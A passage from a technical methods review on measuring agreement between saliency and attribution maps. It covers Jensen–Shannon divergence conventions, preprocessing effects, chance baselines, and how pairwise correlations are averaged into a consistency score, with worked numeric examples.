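Published JSD values may also differ because researchers use different versions of the formula. Some researchers, including Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues, and some software packages use natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. This multiplies every score by 0.693 and lowers the maximum from 1 to 0.693. Others take the square root, which is usually called the Jensen–Shannon distance. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016), for example, uses the square root with base-2 logarithms to evaluate predictions of where people look.

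Unlike JSD itself, its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For a single pixel with values of 1, 0.5 and 0 in three maps, JSD is 0.311 from the first to the second and 0.311 from the second to the third, which add up to 0.622, but it is 1 from the first to the third. The square roots are 0.558, 0.558 and 1, and the first two add up to 1.116, so the inequality holds. This matters for grouping maps by similarity, but not much for reporting how well two of them agree.

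The jensenshannon function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root of the JSD and uses natural logarithms by default. For the four-pixel maps X and Y, it returns 0.238 instead of 0.082. It also rescales any input that doesn't sum to one, so a user who passes in two complete maps to get per-pixel JSD will get a whole-map score without any warning. For per-pixel JSD, each pixel must be entered as a pair of probabilities, x and 1 − x. The first pixel of X and Y gives the pairs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which are also an example in SciPy's documentation. The function returns 0.4645 for them. Squaring this gives 0.216, and dividing by 0.693 gives the earlier value of 0.311.

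Packages differ in whether they return the divergence or its square root. ELKI, a data-mining toolkit, has a separate function for each. A user of the R package philentropy reported on GitHub that its Jensen–Shannon "distance" was really the divergence, and that SciPy returned the square root of that value.

Taking the square root of the divergence or changing the logarithm base doesn't change how pairs of maps rank, but both change averages. Readers can't recover the average divergence from a published average of square roots. For example, if two images have divergences of 0 and 0.64, the average is 0.32. Their square roots are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4, and squaring that gives 0.16.

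The chest X-ray scores of Stefani and colleagues may confuse JSD with its square root. They report similarity as 1 − JSD, so higher is better, along with a chi-square similarity, 1 − Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²/(pᵢ + qᵢ). With base-2 logarithms, JSD is at most half the sum in the chi-square formula. For the network whose maps had almost no correlation with the radiologist's gaze, chi-square similarity was 0.87. The sum was therefore about 0.13, so JSD should have been at most about 0.06 and its similarity score at least about 0.94. The reported score was 0.82. Using the square root of JSD with natural logarithms would give a score of roughly 0.79 to 0.82, so the software may have returned the square root, although the formula in the paper doesn't include one.

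The choice of formula affects how good the score of 0.82 looks. Under the printed formula, two maps of uniform noise would have a similarity of 0.85, which is slightly better than 0.82. With the square root and natural logarithms, the noise would score 0.68, so 0.82 would be clearly better.

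## How do preparation and the choice of measure change the result?

Before scoring two attribution maps, researchers have to merge the colour channels, decide what to do with negative values, and bring both maps to the same scale and size. Some also smooth the maps. Any of these steps can turn weak agreement into strong agreement, or the reverse.

### Colour channels and signs

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a gradient method returns three attributions per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three, but one could also add them up. Suppose one pixel's attributions are 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, and another's are all 0.2. The first pixel looks more important if we keep the largest absolute value (0.6 versus 0.2), but the second does if we add the values (0 versus 0.6). Two people using the same method could therefore get maps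 that disagree. GradCAM doesn't have this problem because it returns one value per position.

In a method such as Integrated Gradients, a negative attribution means that the pixel lowered the class score. We can keep the signs, take absolute values or set negative values to zero. A map and its own negative have r = −1 if we keep the signs and r = 1 if we take absolute values. For the maps (4, −3, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 1, 0), r is 0.25 with signs, 1 with absolute values and 0.68 with negatives set to zero.

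The choice between signed and absolute values affected the results of a well-known experiment. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared each method's maps before and after. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the rank correlation stayed high when they used absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

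In *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of this work, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) blamed the apparent similarity on dropping the attributions' signs and on counting pixels whose attribution is zero only because they match the baseline. After correcting both, they found no correlation between the Integrated Gradients maps of a trained network and a random one.

Taking absolute values can make unrelated attribution maps correlate. Suppose 20% of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0), and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. If we keep the signs, the Pearson correlation (r) between the two products is about zero. If we take absolute values, r is about 0.58, because both products are zero at the same black pixels. If we then leave out the black pixels, r is about zero again. In a photograph,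 the remaining pixels also differ in brightness, so leaving out the black ones would not fully remove the correlation.

Taking absolute values is reasonable if the question is only which regions influenced the score. But it treats evidence for "sheep" the same as evidence against it, which hides an important disagreement when two maps give the same region opposite signs.

### Scaling to the range from 0 to 1

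Stretching a map to the range from 0 to 1 leaves Pearson correlation unchanged, but it can change both versions of JSD.

Extreme pixels can distort the result. Take two 100-pixel maps that each have five highlights, none in common, and a per-pixel JSD of 0.100. If we make one pixel that was dark in both maps ten times as bright as the highlights, scaling shrinks the highlights from 1 to 0.1. Per-pixel JSD falls to 0.005, which looks like nearly perfect agreement. Whole-map JSD falls from 1 to 0.33, because the shared pixel now holds two thirds of each map's brightness. Capping that pixel at the brightness of the other highlights before scaling would return per-pixel JSD to 0.100.

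Stretching also causes a problem for signed maps. If a map's values run from −1 to 1, stretching moves zero to 0.5, so pixels with no attribution become mid-grey. In a GradCAM map, which has no negative values, zero usually stays at 0. A pixel with zero attribution in both raw maps then has values of 0.5 and 0, and contributes 0.311 to per-pixel JSD. If one of five methods had a grey background and the other four had dark ones, four of the ten pairs would score about 0.31, and the average over all pairs would be at least 0.12. Nieradzik and colleagues report much lower averages, 0.05 and 0.06, so they seem to have avoided this, probably by removing the signs before scaling.

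### Enlarging and smoothing

GradCAM maps are much coarser than gradient maps, so we have to resize one before comparing them pixel by pixel. The usual choice is to enlarge the coarse map, but we could also shrink the fine one by averaging its pixels in blocks.

Suppose a gradient map consists of a coarse pattern plus random speckle, and the speckle has nine times the variance of the pattern. If we enlarge a GradCAM map with the same pattern to the size of the gradient map, r between the two maps is 0.32. If we instead average the gradient map over 16-by-16-pixel blocks, the speckle's variance falls by a factor of 256 and r rises to 0.98. For two gradient maps that share the pattern but have unrelated speckle, the same averaging raises r from 0.10 to 0.97.

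So an r of 0.10 between two gradient maps could mean that they highlight unrelated regions, or the same regions with a lot of noise. Calculating r at both resolutions would help distinguish these cases. But averaging loses information if the network depends on individual pixels.

Smoothing has a similar effect, and it also raises the measured agreement between maps that highlight nearby but different pixels. If each map contains a single vertical line one pixel wide, and the two lines are in neighbouring columns of an image 100 pixels wide, r is about zero. Blurring both maps first with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) filter that has a standard deviation of 2 pixels raises r to 0.93.

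In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Before calculating correlations, they smoothed each map by fitting a cubic curve to stretches of 31 samples (about 0.06 seconds) to reduce noise in the gradients and keep the positions of the peaks stable. Their correlations therefore measure agreement between smoothed maps, and the raw maps may agree less.

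Eye-movement researchers routinely blur recorded gaze positions. Bylinskii and colleagues used a blur with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in their setup. They note that different measures rank prediction models much more similarly once researchers have tuned the models for blur, scale and the tendency to look at the centre, so some apparent disagreements between measures come from differences in preparation.

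### Why pixel counts mislead

If the 50,176 pixels of two unrelated 224 by 224 maps were independent random numbers, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of 1/√50,175, or about 0.004. An r of 0.2 would then be about 45 standard deviations from zero, and statistical software would report an extremely small p-value.

Pixels in an attribution map are rarely independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. In some modern networks the last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 cells, so a GradCAM map contains 49 numbers, however much we enlarge it. If those cells are independent, chance correlations between two such maps have a standard deviation of about 1/√48, or 0.14. An r of 0.2 is then only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, which could easily happen by chance. With 14 by 14 cells, the standard deviation is 0.07.

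The effective number of pixels is the number of independent values that would produce the same spread, and it depends on both maps. If one map is smooth but the other is pixel-by-pixel noise, chance correlations are still within about 0.004 of zero, because the noise averages out over each smooth region. Blurring both maps makes chance correlations larger.

Averaging over images reduces the effect of chance. For 270 images, the standard deviation of the average r would be about 0.009 even with 49 cells per map, so an average of 0.1 would be clearly above zero. Nieradzik and colleagues report that using more images did not change their outcomes, and they take this to establish statistical significance. It does suggest they had enough images for a stable average. But if most photographs have their subject in the middle, unrelated maps may average above zero however many images we use.

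### Baselines that resemble real maps

Random noise is the easiest baseline to beat, because almost any map would have a correlation near zero with it. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 images with noise and found average rank correlations of −0.0005 with the signs kept and 0.0003 with them removed. These values are about as close to zero as expected for independent pixels.

A better random map has the same smoothness as the real one. We can make one by blurring noise until neighbouring pixels are as similar as in the real map, then replacing its values with the real map's values in rank order. We can also shift the real map sideways and downwards by random amounts, wrapping pixels that leave one edge around to the opposite edge. Scoring a thousand such random maps shows how often chance alone would produce the observed score.

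We can include photographers' habits in the chance baseline by comparing method A's map of one photograph with method B's map of another and averaging over many such mismatched pairs. If r averages 0.40 for the same image and 0.20 for different images, half of the apparent agreement doesn't depend on the particular image. We can also express the score as a share of the possible improvement over chance, (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.25. Bylinskii and colleagues similarly rescale their scores using the distance between chance and the best attainable score.

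The baseline needs to be calculated separately for each measure. In one study's gaze data, a map from another photograph scored better than a uniform map on Pearson correlation but much worse on Kullback–Leibler divergence because it contained more zeros.

It also takes little effort to compare each method's map with a blurred spot in the centre of the image, which scored 0.38 on the gaze maps. If each method agrees with the spot as well as it agrees with the other methods, a shared bias towards the centre may explain why the methods agree.

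An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a trained network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to the maps of some attribution methods. They explained the similarity for a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The gradient is therefore the same throughout a uniform area and changes at edges, even if the weights are random. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* that gradient maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, which they attribute to the strong dependence between neighbouring pixels.

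Partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left after we account for edges. If r is the correlation between two maps, and a and b are their correlations with the edge map, it is:

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two maps correlate at 0.40 with each other and each correlates at 0.60 with the edge map. Their partial correlation, controlling for the edge map, is (0.40 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.06, so edges could account for nearly all of the agreement. The agreement isn't necessarily spurious, because the network may use edges to recognise objects, in which case faithful maps should highlight them.

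### What other measures ignore

Some researchers use other measures instead of Pearson correlation and JSD. The table shows what each measure ignores and how it scores two simple cases.

| Measure | What it ignores | A map and its inverse | Unrelated random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Overall brightness and contrast | −1 | About 0 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Everything except the order of the pixels | −1 | About 0 |
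| Top-k overlap | Everything outside the k highest values | 0 if k is at most half the pixels | k/n for n pixels |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Distances larger than its window | Negative or near 0 | About 0 for high-contrast noise |
| Mutual information | Which values are high and which are low | Maximum | Slightly above 0 |

Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to the ranks of the values. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) points out that maps with different values can therefore still correlate highly if the order of their values is similar. However, the order of the faintest pixels counts as much as that of the brightest. Suppose two 100-pixel maps have the same five highlights, and the other 95 pixels contain unrelated noise too faint to see. Pearson's r is close to 1, but Spearman correlation is only about 0.14 because most of the ranks are random. If those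 95 pixels were exactly zero in both maps, they would all share the same rank, and Spearman correlation would be close to 1.

Rank correlation and Pearson correlation can also differ in practice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the weight-randomisation test on an image classifier and found that randomising the final classification layer reduced rank correlation more than Pearson correlation. Someone looking only at the Pearson scores would have concluded that the maps changed less.

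Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) also defines stricter versions that require a shared feature to have the same position, the same sign or both. If one method's top five features, in order, are A, B, C, D and E, and another's are A, C, B, D and F, the overlap is 4/5. Only A and D are in the same position, so requiring matching positions lowers it to 2/5.

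The overlap between top features can also be high by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features for a data set about criminal defendants. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so the overlap can't be lower than 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71.

They consider top-k overlap meaningless for single pixels and apply it instead to superpixels, which are larger image segments. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on superpixels, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels. They suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely we divide the image. That is plausible given how much averaging can raise r, but the two comparisons also use different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same sort of formula, so we would expect them to agree more.

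SSIM compares small windows of two images and averages the results. For windows A and B, the score is:

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The μ terms are the means, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and σ_AB is the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Unlike Pearson correlation, SSIM changes if we shuffle the pixels of both maps in the same way, because this puts different pixels in each window. When both windows are completely dark, only the constants remain and the score is 1, so large shared backgrounds raise the average score.

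Noise lowers SSIM. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, for given mean values and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. A low score may therefore show only that a method is noisy. They raise this as an objection to the weight-randomisation test, in which a low score counts in a method's favour, but it applies equally to comparisons between methods.

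Contrast affects how strongly noise lowers the SSIM score. With the usual C₂ of 0.0009 for maps between 0 and 1, two windows of unrelated noise spread evenly over that range score about 0.005. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and the windows have the same mean, the constant dominates and they score about 0.82. Stretching the maps' contrast before comparing them can therefore change the score for the same noise from one that indicates agreement to one that indicates disagreement.

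Daroya and colleagues replaced SSIM with Spearman correlation in their test, which compares each method's maps with other maps from the same method. GradCAM's score rose from 64.7% to 77.8% and LIME's from 60.1% to 66.9%, while the other five methods' scores changed by less than 2 percentage points. GradCAM ranked first with both measures, but its lead grew from 1.4 points to 11, and LIME rose from fourth to second.

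Mutual information measures how much knowing a pixel's value in one map reduces uncertainty about its value in the other. It detects any relationship, including curved ones that Pearson correlation misses. But it gives a map and its inverse the highest possible score, although the pixels most important in one are the least important in the other. It also requires sorting the values into bins, which makes unrelated maps appear to share some information by chance. With eight bins per map, two unrelated maps of 196 independent cells would score about 0.18 bits, compared with less than 0.001 bits for maps of 50,176 independent pixels.

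### Ranks or amplitudes?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about what they count as disagreement between two explanations. Twenty-four said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME's coefficients, for example, are a different quantity from SHAP's Shapley values.

Twenty-one of them looked for differences in the set of top features, usually five to ten, and 18 looked for differences in the order of those features. Nineteen looked for differences in sign. One described a loan application in which one method counted a past bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against the denial. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

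These answers support using rank-based measures and keeping the signs. They are less decisive for images, because salary and credit score have meanings of their own, whereas the relative rank of two individual pixels is of no interest. Pearson correlation also avoids part of the objection because it cancels differences in units, but it doesn't help when one method exaggerates large values relative to small ones, as squaring a map would.

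Arends and colleagues chose Pearson correlation because they think the size of an attribution is informative. Their maps often varied continuously and by small amounts, which they interpret as the model's varying sensitivity to different parts of the signal. They wanted to compare both shape and amplitude. Since Pearson's r ignores overall contrast, "amplitude" can only mean the height of one peak relative to others in the same map. A rank correlation would discard much of that information, because it can't distinguish a peak that is slightly higher than the next from one that is ten times higher. Arends and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations as a check and got similar results, so the choice made little difference for their smoothed maps.

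## How are pairwise scores averaged into one consistency value?

Five attribution methods form ten pairs, so a study with 270 images produces 2,700 correlations. Nieradzik and colleagues reduce such a collection to a single consistency value in three steps:

1. On every image, calculate the Pearson correlation between the maps of each pair of methods.
2. For each pair, average the correlations over all images. The averages fill a table with one row and one column per method, the agreement matrix.
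3. Average the entries above the diagonal of the matrix.

For m methods there are m(m − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, so the formula is:

Consistency = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the average correlation between methods i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs with i < j. The entries below the diagonal repeat those above it. Each diagonal entry is a method's correlation with itself, which is always 1, so including the diagonal would inflate the result. If the ten pairs average 0.20, the full table of 25 cells averages 0.36.

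Nieradzik and colleagues call the table a confusion matrix, which usually means a table comparing a classifier's predicted classes with the true ones. They define the consistency value for Jensen–Shannon divergence in the same way as for Pearson correlation. Since a low divergence means high agreement, a higher consistency value for Jensen–Shannon divergence means that the maps are less consistent.

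The paper also compares the wood maps with the anatomists' markings but doesn't specify whether those comparisons count towards the average. Treating the markings as a sixth method would add five pairs to the ten. If the ten pairs averaged 0.20 and the five new ones 0.10, the consistency value would fall to 0.17.

### Missing scores

The table shows invented correlations for three methods and two images.

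| Pair | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The consistency value is 0.9/3, or 0.30. Averaging the three pairs on each image first gives 0.4 and 0.2, and the average of those is also 0.30.

The order of averaging matters if some scores are missing. Suppose method C returns a blank map for the second image, so its two correlations for that image are undefined. If we leave them out and average over images first, the consistency value is 0.33. If we average over pairs first, it is 0.45, because the second image's average then comes only from A and B, which agree well. Counting the undefined correlations as zero gives 0.28. A study with many blank maps therefore needs to report how it handled them.

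### The value depends on which methods we include

Suppose any two methods of the same family correlate at 0.8 and any two methods of different families at 0.1. With three methods from one family and two from another, four pairs are within a family and six are between families. The consistency value is (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1)/10 = 0.38.

If we replace one method from the smaller family with another from the larger one, the split becomes four and one. Six pairs are then within a family and four are between families, so the value rises to 0.52, even though the families agree as well as before and the maps from the other four methods haven't changed.

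| How five methods divide into families | Pairs within a family | Pairs between families | Consistency value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 + 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 3 + 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.24 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |

Nieradzik and colleagues used three class activation methods and two gradient methods. Another group could study the same network and images with a different set of five methods and get a very different consistency value, even if both groups did everything correctly.

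Even when the families are balanced, the consistency value depends on the number of methods. With one method from each of two families, the value is 0.10. With two from each it is 0.33, with five from each it is 0.41, and it approaches 0.45 as we add more. The value rises because the share of pairs that are within a family grows from zero to nearly half. Since researchers have published many variants of GradCAM, a study that tries to be comprehensive can easily raise its consistency value by including several of them.

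### What to report besides the average

The simplest remedy is to report the full agreement matrix. Five methods give only ten pairwise scores, and readers can see whether an average of 0.38 comes from ten similar correlations or from two groups of methods that hardly agree with each other. They can also recalculate the average for the methods that another study used.

The matrix becomes harder to read as methods are added. The 12 methods that Arends and colleagues compared, for example, make 66 pairs. With that many pairs, it helps to average those within families and those between families separately. In the invented example, these averages are 0.8 and 0.1 for both the 3 + 2 and the 4 + 1 split, so swapping a method doesn't change them.

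Averaging scores within groups of methods requires deciding which methods belong together, and their names can mislead. In the study by Arends and colleagues, Gradient × Input hardly correlated with the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, although all three use gradients. It correlated moderately with Integrated Gradients and other methods that compare the input with a baseline. Agreement within groups also varied, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.96 among the baseline methods but mostly below 0.10 among the activation-based methods.

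Researchers should define the families from the methods' formulas before calculating any scores. Grouping the methods by looking at the matrix would make the averages within families high by construction.

A third option is to report each method's average agreement with all the others. This can identify one method that disagrees with the rest, perhaps because of a software error. But this average also depends on which methods are included. In the 3 + 2 example, each method in the larger family averages 0.45 and each method in the smaller one averages 0.275, only because the larger family has more methods in the study. The averages therefore should not be used to rank the methods by quality.

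Taking the median of the ten pairwise scores instead of the mean makes the problem worse. The median is 0.1 for the 3 + 2 split and 0.8 for the 4 + 1 split.

### Why the average can't reach −1

A single Pearson correlation can be as low as −1, but the average over all pairs of m methods can't fall below −1/(m − 1). To see why, we first standardise each map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every map a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 without changing the correlations.

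We then add the m standardised maps together, pixel by pixel. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. For standardised maps the covariance is the correlation, so if the average correlation is r̄, the variance of the sum is:

m + m(m − 1) r̄

A variance can't be negative, so r̄ must be at least −1/(m − 1). *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?* gives this proof for any set of correlations, and *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) gives a similar one for when all the correlations are equal.

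The lowest possible average Pearson correlation is −1 for two methods, −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and about −0.09 for 12. It rises because three or more maps can't all be opposites of each other. If maps B and C are both the inverse of map A, they are identical, and the three correlations of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33.

Five maps can reach the limit of −0.25 if each highlights a different fifth of the image and leaves the rest dark. Their sum is then the same at every pixel, so it has no variance. *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?* illustrates the limit with a stick broken at random into n pieces. Because the total length is fixed, a longer piece leaves less for the others, and the correlation between any two pieces is exactly −1/(n − 1).

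This makes the scale of the consistency value lopsided. With five methods it runs from −0.25 to 1.

Per-pixel JSD has a similar limit at the other end of the scale. The JSD version of consistency can't exceed 0.6 for five methods, even though a single pair can reach 1. If a pixel's value is 0 or 1 in each map, the five maps disagree most when three give one value and two give the other. Six of the ten pairs then differ completely, so the average is 0.6. Values between 0 and 1 can't raise it, because JSD is a convex function of the two values. Whole-map JSD can still average 1, because any number of maps can highlight separate regions.

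### What the average correlation measures

The same calculation gives the consistency value a more concrete meaning. If we average the standardised maps instead of adding them up, we divide the sum by m and its variance by m². The variance of the average map is then:

(1 + (m − 1) r̄)/m

*Extending physical chemistry to populations of living organisms* (Di and Roehner, 2012) uses the version for sums to measure how strongly insects influence each other. Di and Roehner photographed a box of ants at intervals and counted the ants in one part of it. The count varies much more if the ants follow each other than if they move independently, so researchers can calculate the average correlation between ants from this variation without tracking any individual.

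The formula measures how much contrast remains when we average the standardised maps. Regions that all the methods highlight stay bright, while highlights that differ between methods partly cancel out. For example, the four-pixel maps X = (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and Y = (0.5, 1, 0, 0) have a correlation of 0.64. Standardising them gives about (1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90) and (0.30, 1.51, −0.90, −0.90). Their average is (0.90, 0.90, −0.90, −0.90), which has a variance of 0.82, the same value as (1 + 0.64)/2.

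If five maps agree perfectly, their average has a variance of 1. The variance falls to 0.50 when their average correlation is 0.38, and to 0.20 when they are uncorrelated. As more maps are added, it approaches zero if they are uncorrelated, or the average correlation r̄ if they are correlated. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper about shrinking the test sets used to evaluate AI models, derives the same result for errors that several models share. Averaging over more models that behave alike does not remove the shared part of their errors. For attribution maps, the shared part may include mistakes common to all the methods. The variance of the average map also limits how closely the maps can match a reference map on average.

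Rearranging the formula gives a faster way to compute the average correlation in large studies. If the average of an image's m standardised maps has variance V, their average pairwise correlation is (mV − 1)/(m − 1). With 16 methods, we can compute one average map per image instead of 120 separate correlations, although we would still need those correlations to print the matrix.

Psychologists also use the average correlation to check whether the items of a questionnaire belong together. One version of their usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is calculated from the average correlation between items, r̄, and the number of items, m, as m r̄/(1 + (m − 1) r̄) (Cortina, 1993). With r̄ at 0.38, alpha is 0.75 for five items and 0.91 for 16. Many researchers consider 0.70 acceptable, yet an average of 0.38 can come from two families of methods that correlate with each other at only 0.1. The plain average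 is better than alpha for comparing studies with different numbers of methods, because alpha rises with m even when the average correlation stays the same.

### Should we average correlations directly?

Some statisticians advise against averaging correlations directly. They first convert each one with Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

They then average the z values and convert the result back to a correlation. For correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, the z values are 1.47 and 0.10. Their average is 0.79, which converts back to a correlation of 0.66. The plain average of the two correlations is 0.50.

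Fisher designed the conversion for estimating a correlation from a sample. If the true correlation is close to 1, estimates can fall well below it but only slightly above it, so their distribution is skewed. The z values follow a nearly symmetrical bell curve, and their spread hardly depends on the true correlation. This makes them convenient for calculating confidence intervals and combining several estimates of the same quantity.

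Each correlation in an agreement matrix estimates a different quantity. GradCAM may agree closely with ScoreCAM and hardly at all with the plain gradient, and there is no single true correlation behind the two scores. Averaging with Fisher's z gives more weight to high correlations, which often come from closely related methods. It would raise the value for the 3 + 2 split from 0.38 to 0.46 and for the 4 + 1 split from 0.52 to 0.60. It also fails if two maps are identical, because z is infinite when r is 1.

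Fisher's z-transform is easier to justify when averaging one pair's correlations over many images, but the gain is small. The plain average of estimated correlations is slightly too close to zero. For maps with 49 independent cells and a true correlation of 0.5, the error is only about 0.004. The true agreement between two methods also varies from image to image, and the plain average weights these differences evenly.

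The two procedures give almost the same result when all the correlations are low. For 0.2 and 0.1, both give 0.15. The choice matters when some correlations are above about 0.8 and others are near zero. In that case, a study should state which procedure it used and whether it applied that procedure to images, pairs or both. The lower limit and the variance formula hold only for the plain average.

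### How uncertain is the value?

A different sample of images would have given a somewhat different consistency value. To estimate how much the value would vary, we need to know how many independent observations it is based on, and the 2,700 correlations in the opening example are not independent.

Every method appears in four of the ten pairs, so if GradCAM highlights the wrong corner of one photograph, four correlations drop together. An unusual photograph may also lower all ten. Because the ten scores for an image are not independent, the sampling unit is the image, and the study has 270 observations.

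Suppose each correlation has a standard deviation of 0.3 over the images, and the scores of any two pairs correlate at 0.5. By the same variance formula as before, the average of the ten scores on one image has a variance of 0.09 × (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 0.0495. Dividing by 270 images and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.014, so the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.03 to either side of the consistency value. If we wrongly treated all 2,700 scores as independent, we would get a standard error of 0.3/√2,700, or about 0.006, which is less than half the correct value.

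A bootstrap gives an interval without any assumptions about how the pairs are related. We draw 270 images at random, with replacement, from the original 270, keep all ten correlations of each drawn image together, and recalculate the consistency value. We repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the recalculated values as the interval. This takes little computing time because it reuses the stored correlations.

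The same procedure works for the average within families, the average between families, or the difference between two networks. In their later study, Nieradzik and colleagues averaged correlations over 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, for two networks. To compare two such averages, we would draw one set of images each time and use it for both networks. Photographs on which all methods agree easily then raise both averages, so their effect largely cancels out in the difference.

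Sometimes even the images are not independent. Arends and colleagues' test set contained 1,351 electrocardiograms from only 250 patients, and some patients contributed many more than others. Recordings of the same heart tend to look alike, so we should draw whole patients instead of single recordings. If the agreement scores for one patient's recordings had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 2.6 times as large as for 1,351 independent recordings. Aerial photographs of the same field could cause a similar problem.

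Images can have very different scores even when the interval around their average is narrow. A consistency value of 0.38 may come from images that all score about 0.38, or from a collection in which half score 0.76 and half score 0. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) raises this issue for faithfulness tests, which researchers usually average over a whole collection even if they want to know whether to trust one particular map. The paper ranks the attribution methods separately on each image and measures how well the rankings agree. We could check an agreement matrix similarly by ranking the ten pairs on every image. If the rankings differ greatly, the matrix doesn't describe a typical image.

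Resampling images also leaves out the effect of retraining the network. Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each diagnosis, starting from different random weights, and averaged over them. An interval computed from one network applies only to that network.

Bootstrapping the methods in the same way would be a mistake. Researchers choose methods deliberately, not at random, and drawing with replacement would often select the same method twice. With five methods, one pair in five would on average consist of a method and its own copy, with a correlation of 1. Leaving out one method at a time is a better check. For the 3 + 2 split, the consistency value is 0.33 without a member of the larger family and 0.45 without a member of the smaller one. Either change is larger than the 0.03 margin from sampling images, so collecting more images would do little to make the value more certain.

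## What have studies found when they measured agreement?

Attribution methods agree only weakly on average, but closely related methods can give almost the same map. The four average correlations that Nieradzik and colleagues published in 2024 range from 0.10 to 0.48. In other studies, individual pairs of methods score from about zero to 0.96.

### Wood fibres and fertilised crops

The first two averages date from February 2024. For each, Nieradzik and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network design from 2022. One network identified wood species, a task on which an earlier ConvNeXt had matched human experts. The other identified fertiliser treatments with about 75% accuracy.

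They compared five methods: GradCAM, ScoreCAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and SmoothGradCAM++, a GradCAM variant that adds noise to the image as SmoothGrad does.

| Images | Number of images | Average Pearson r | Average per-pixel JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood fibre | 270 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Fertilised crops | About 300 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

On the wood images, only GradCAM and ScoreCAM showed notable agreement, with r just over 0.4. If the average covers ten pairs, the other nine averaged about 0.14. If it also covers the five comparisons with the anatomists' markings, the other 14 averaged about 0.15.

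Nieradzik and colleagues explain the exception by noting that GradCAM and ScoreCAM both combine the network's last feature maps, while the gradient methods work back through every layer to the input pixels. But methods from the same family evidently don't always agree. SmoothGradCAM++ also uses the last feature maps, yet it didn't agree well with the other two, and its map of one wood vessel looked like pure noise. Agreement between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad was also below 0.4, although SmoothGrad is only an average of gradients.

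None of the five methods reached a Pearson correlation of 0.3 with the anatomists' markings. The plain gradient came closest to the markings on Pearson correlation, and GradCAM did on JSD. Nieradzik and colleagues found that the JSD result better matched what they saw in the maps. But per-pixel JSD depends on brightness, so GradCAM may have done well partly because its maps were about as bright overall as the markings.

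On the wood images, different methods scored best on Deletion and Insertion, but on the crop photographs GradCAM scored best on both, with 0.201 on Deletion and 0.674 on Insertion. The plain gradient had the best Deletion score on the wood images, but on the crop photographs it ranked fourth of five on Deletion and last on Insertion. The maps therefore differed enough for the choice of method to matter, and no ranking held for both collections.

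Agreement can also depend on which class the maps explain. Nieradzik and colleagues computed maps for one crop photograph, using first the wrong class, "unfertilised", and then the correct one. The plain gradient highlighted the plants both times. GradCAM mainly highlighted the soil for the wrong class and the plants for the correct one, so the two methods highlighted similar areas only for the correct class. This is a single example, but it suggests that studies should report which class their maps explain.

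### Is a divergence of 0.05 weak agreement?

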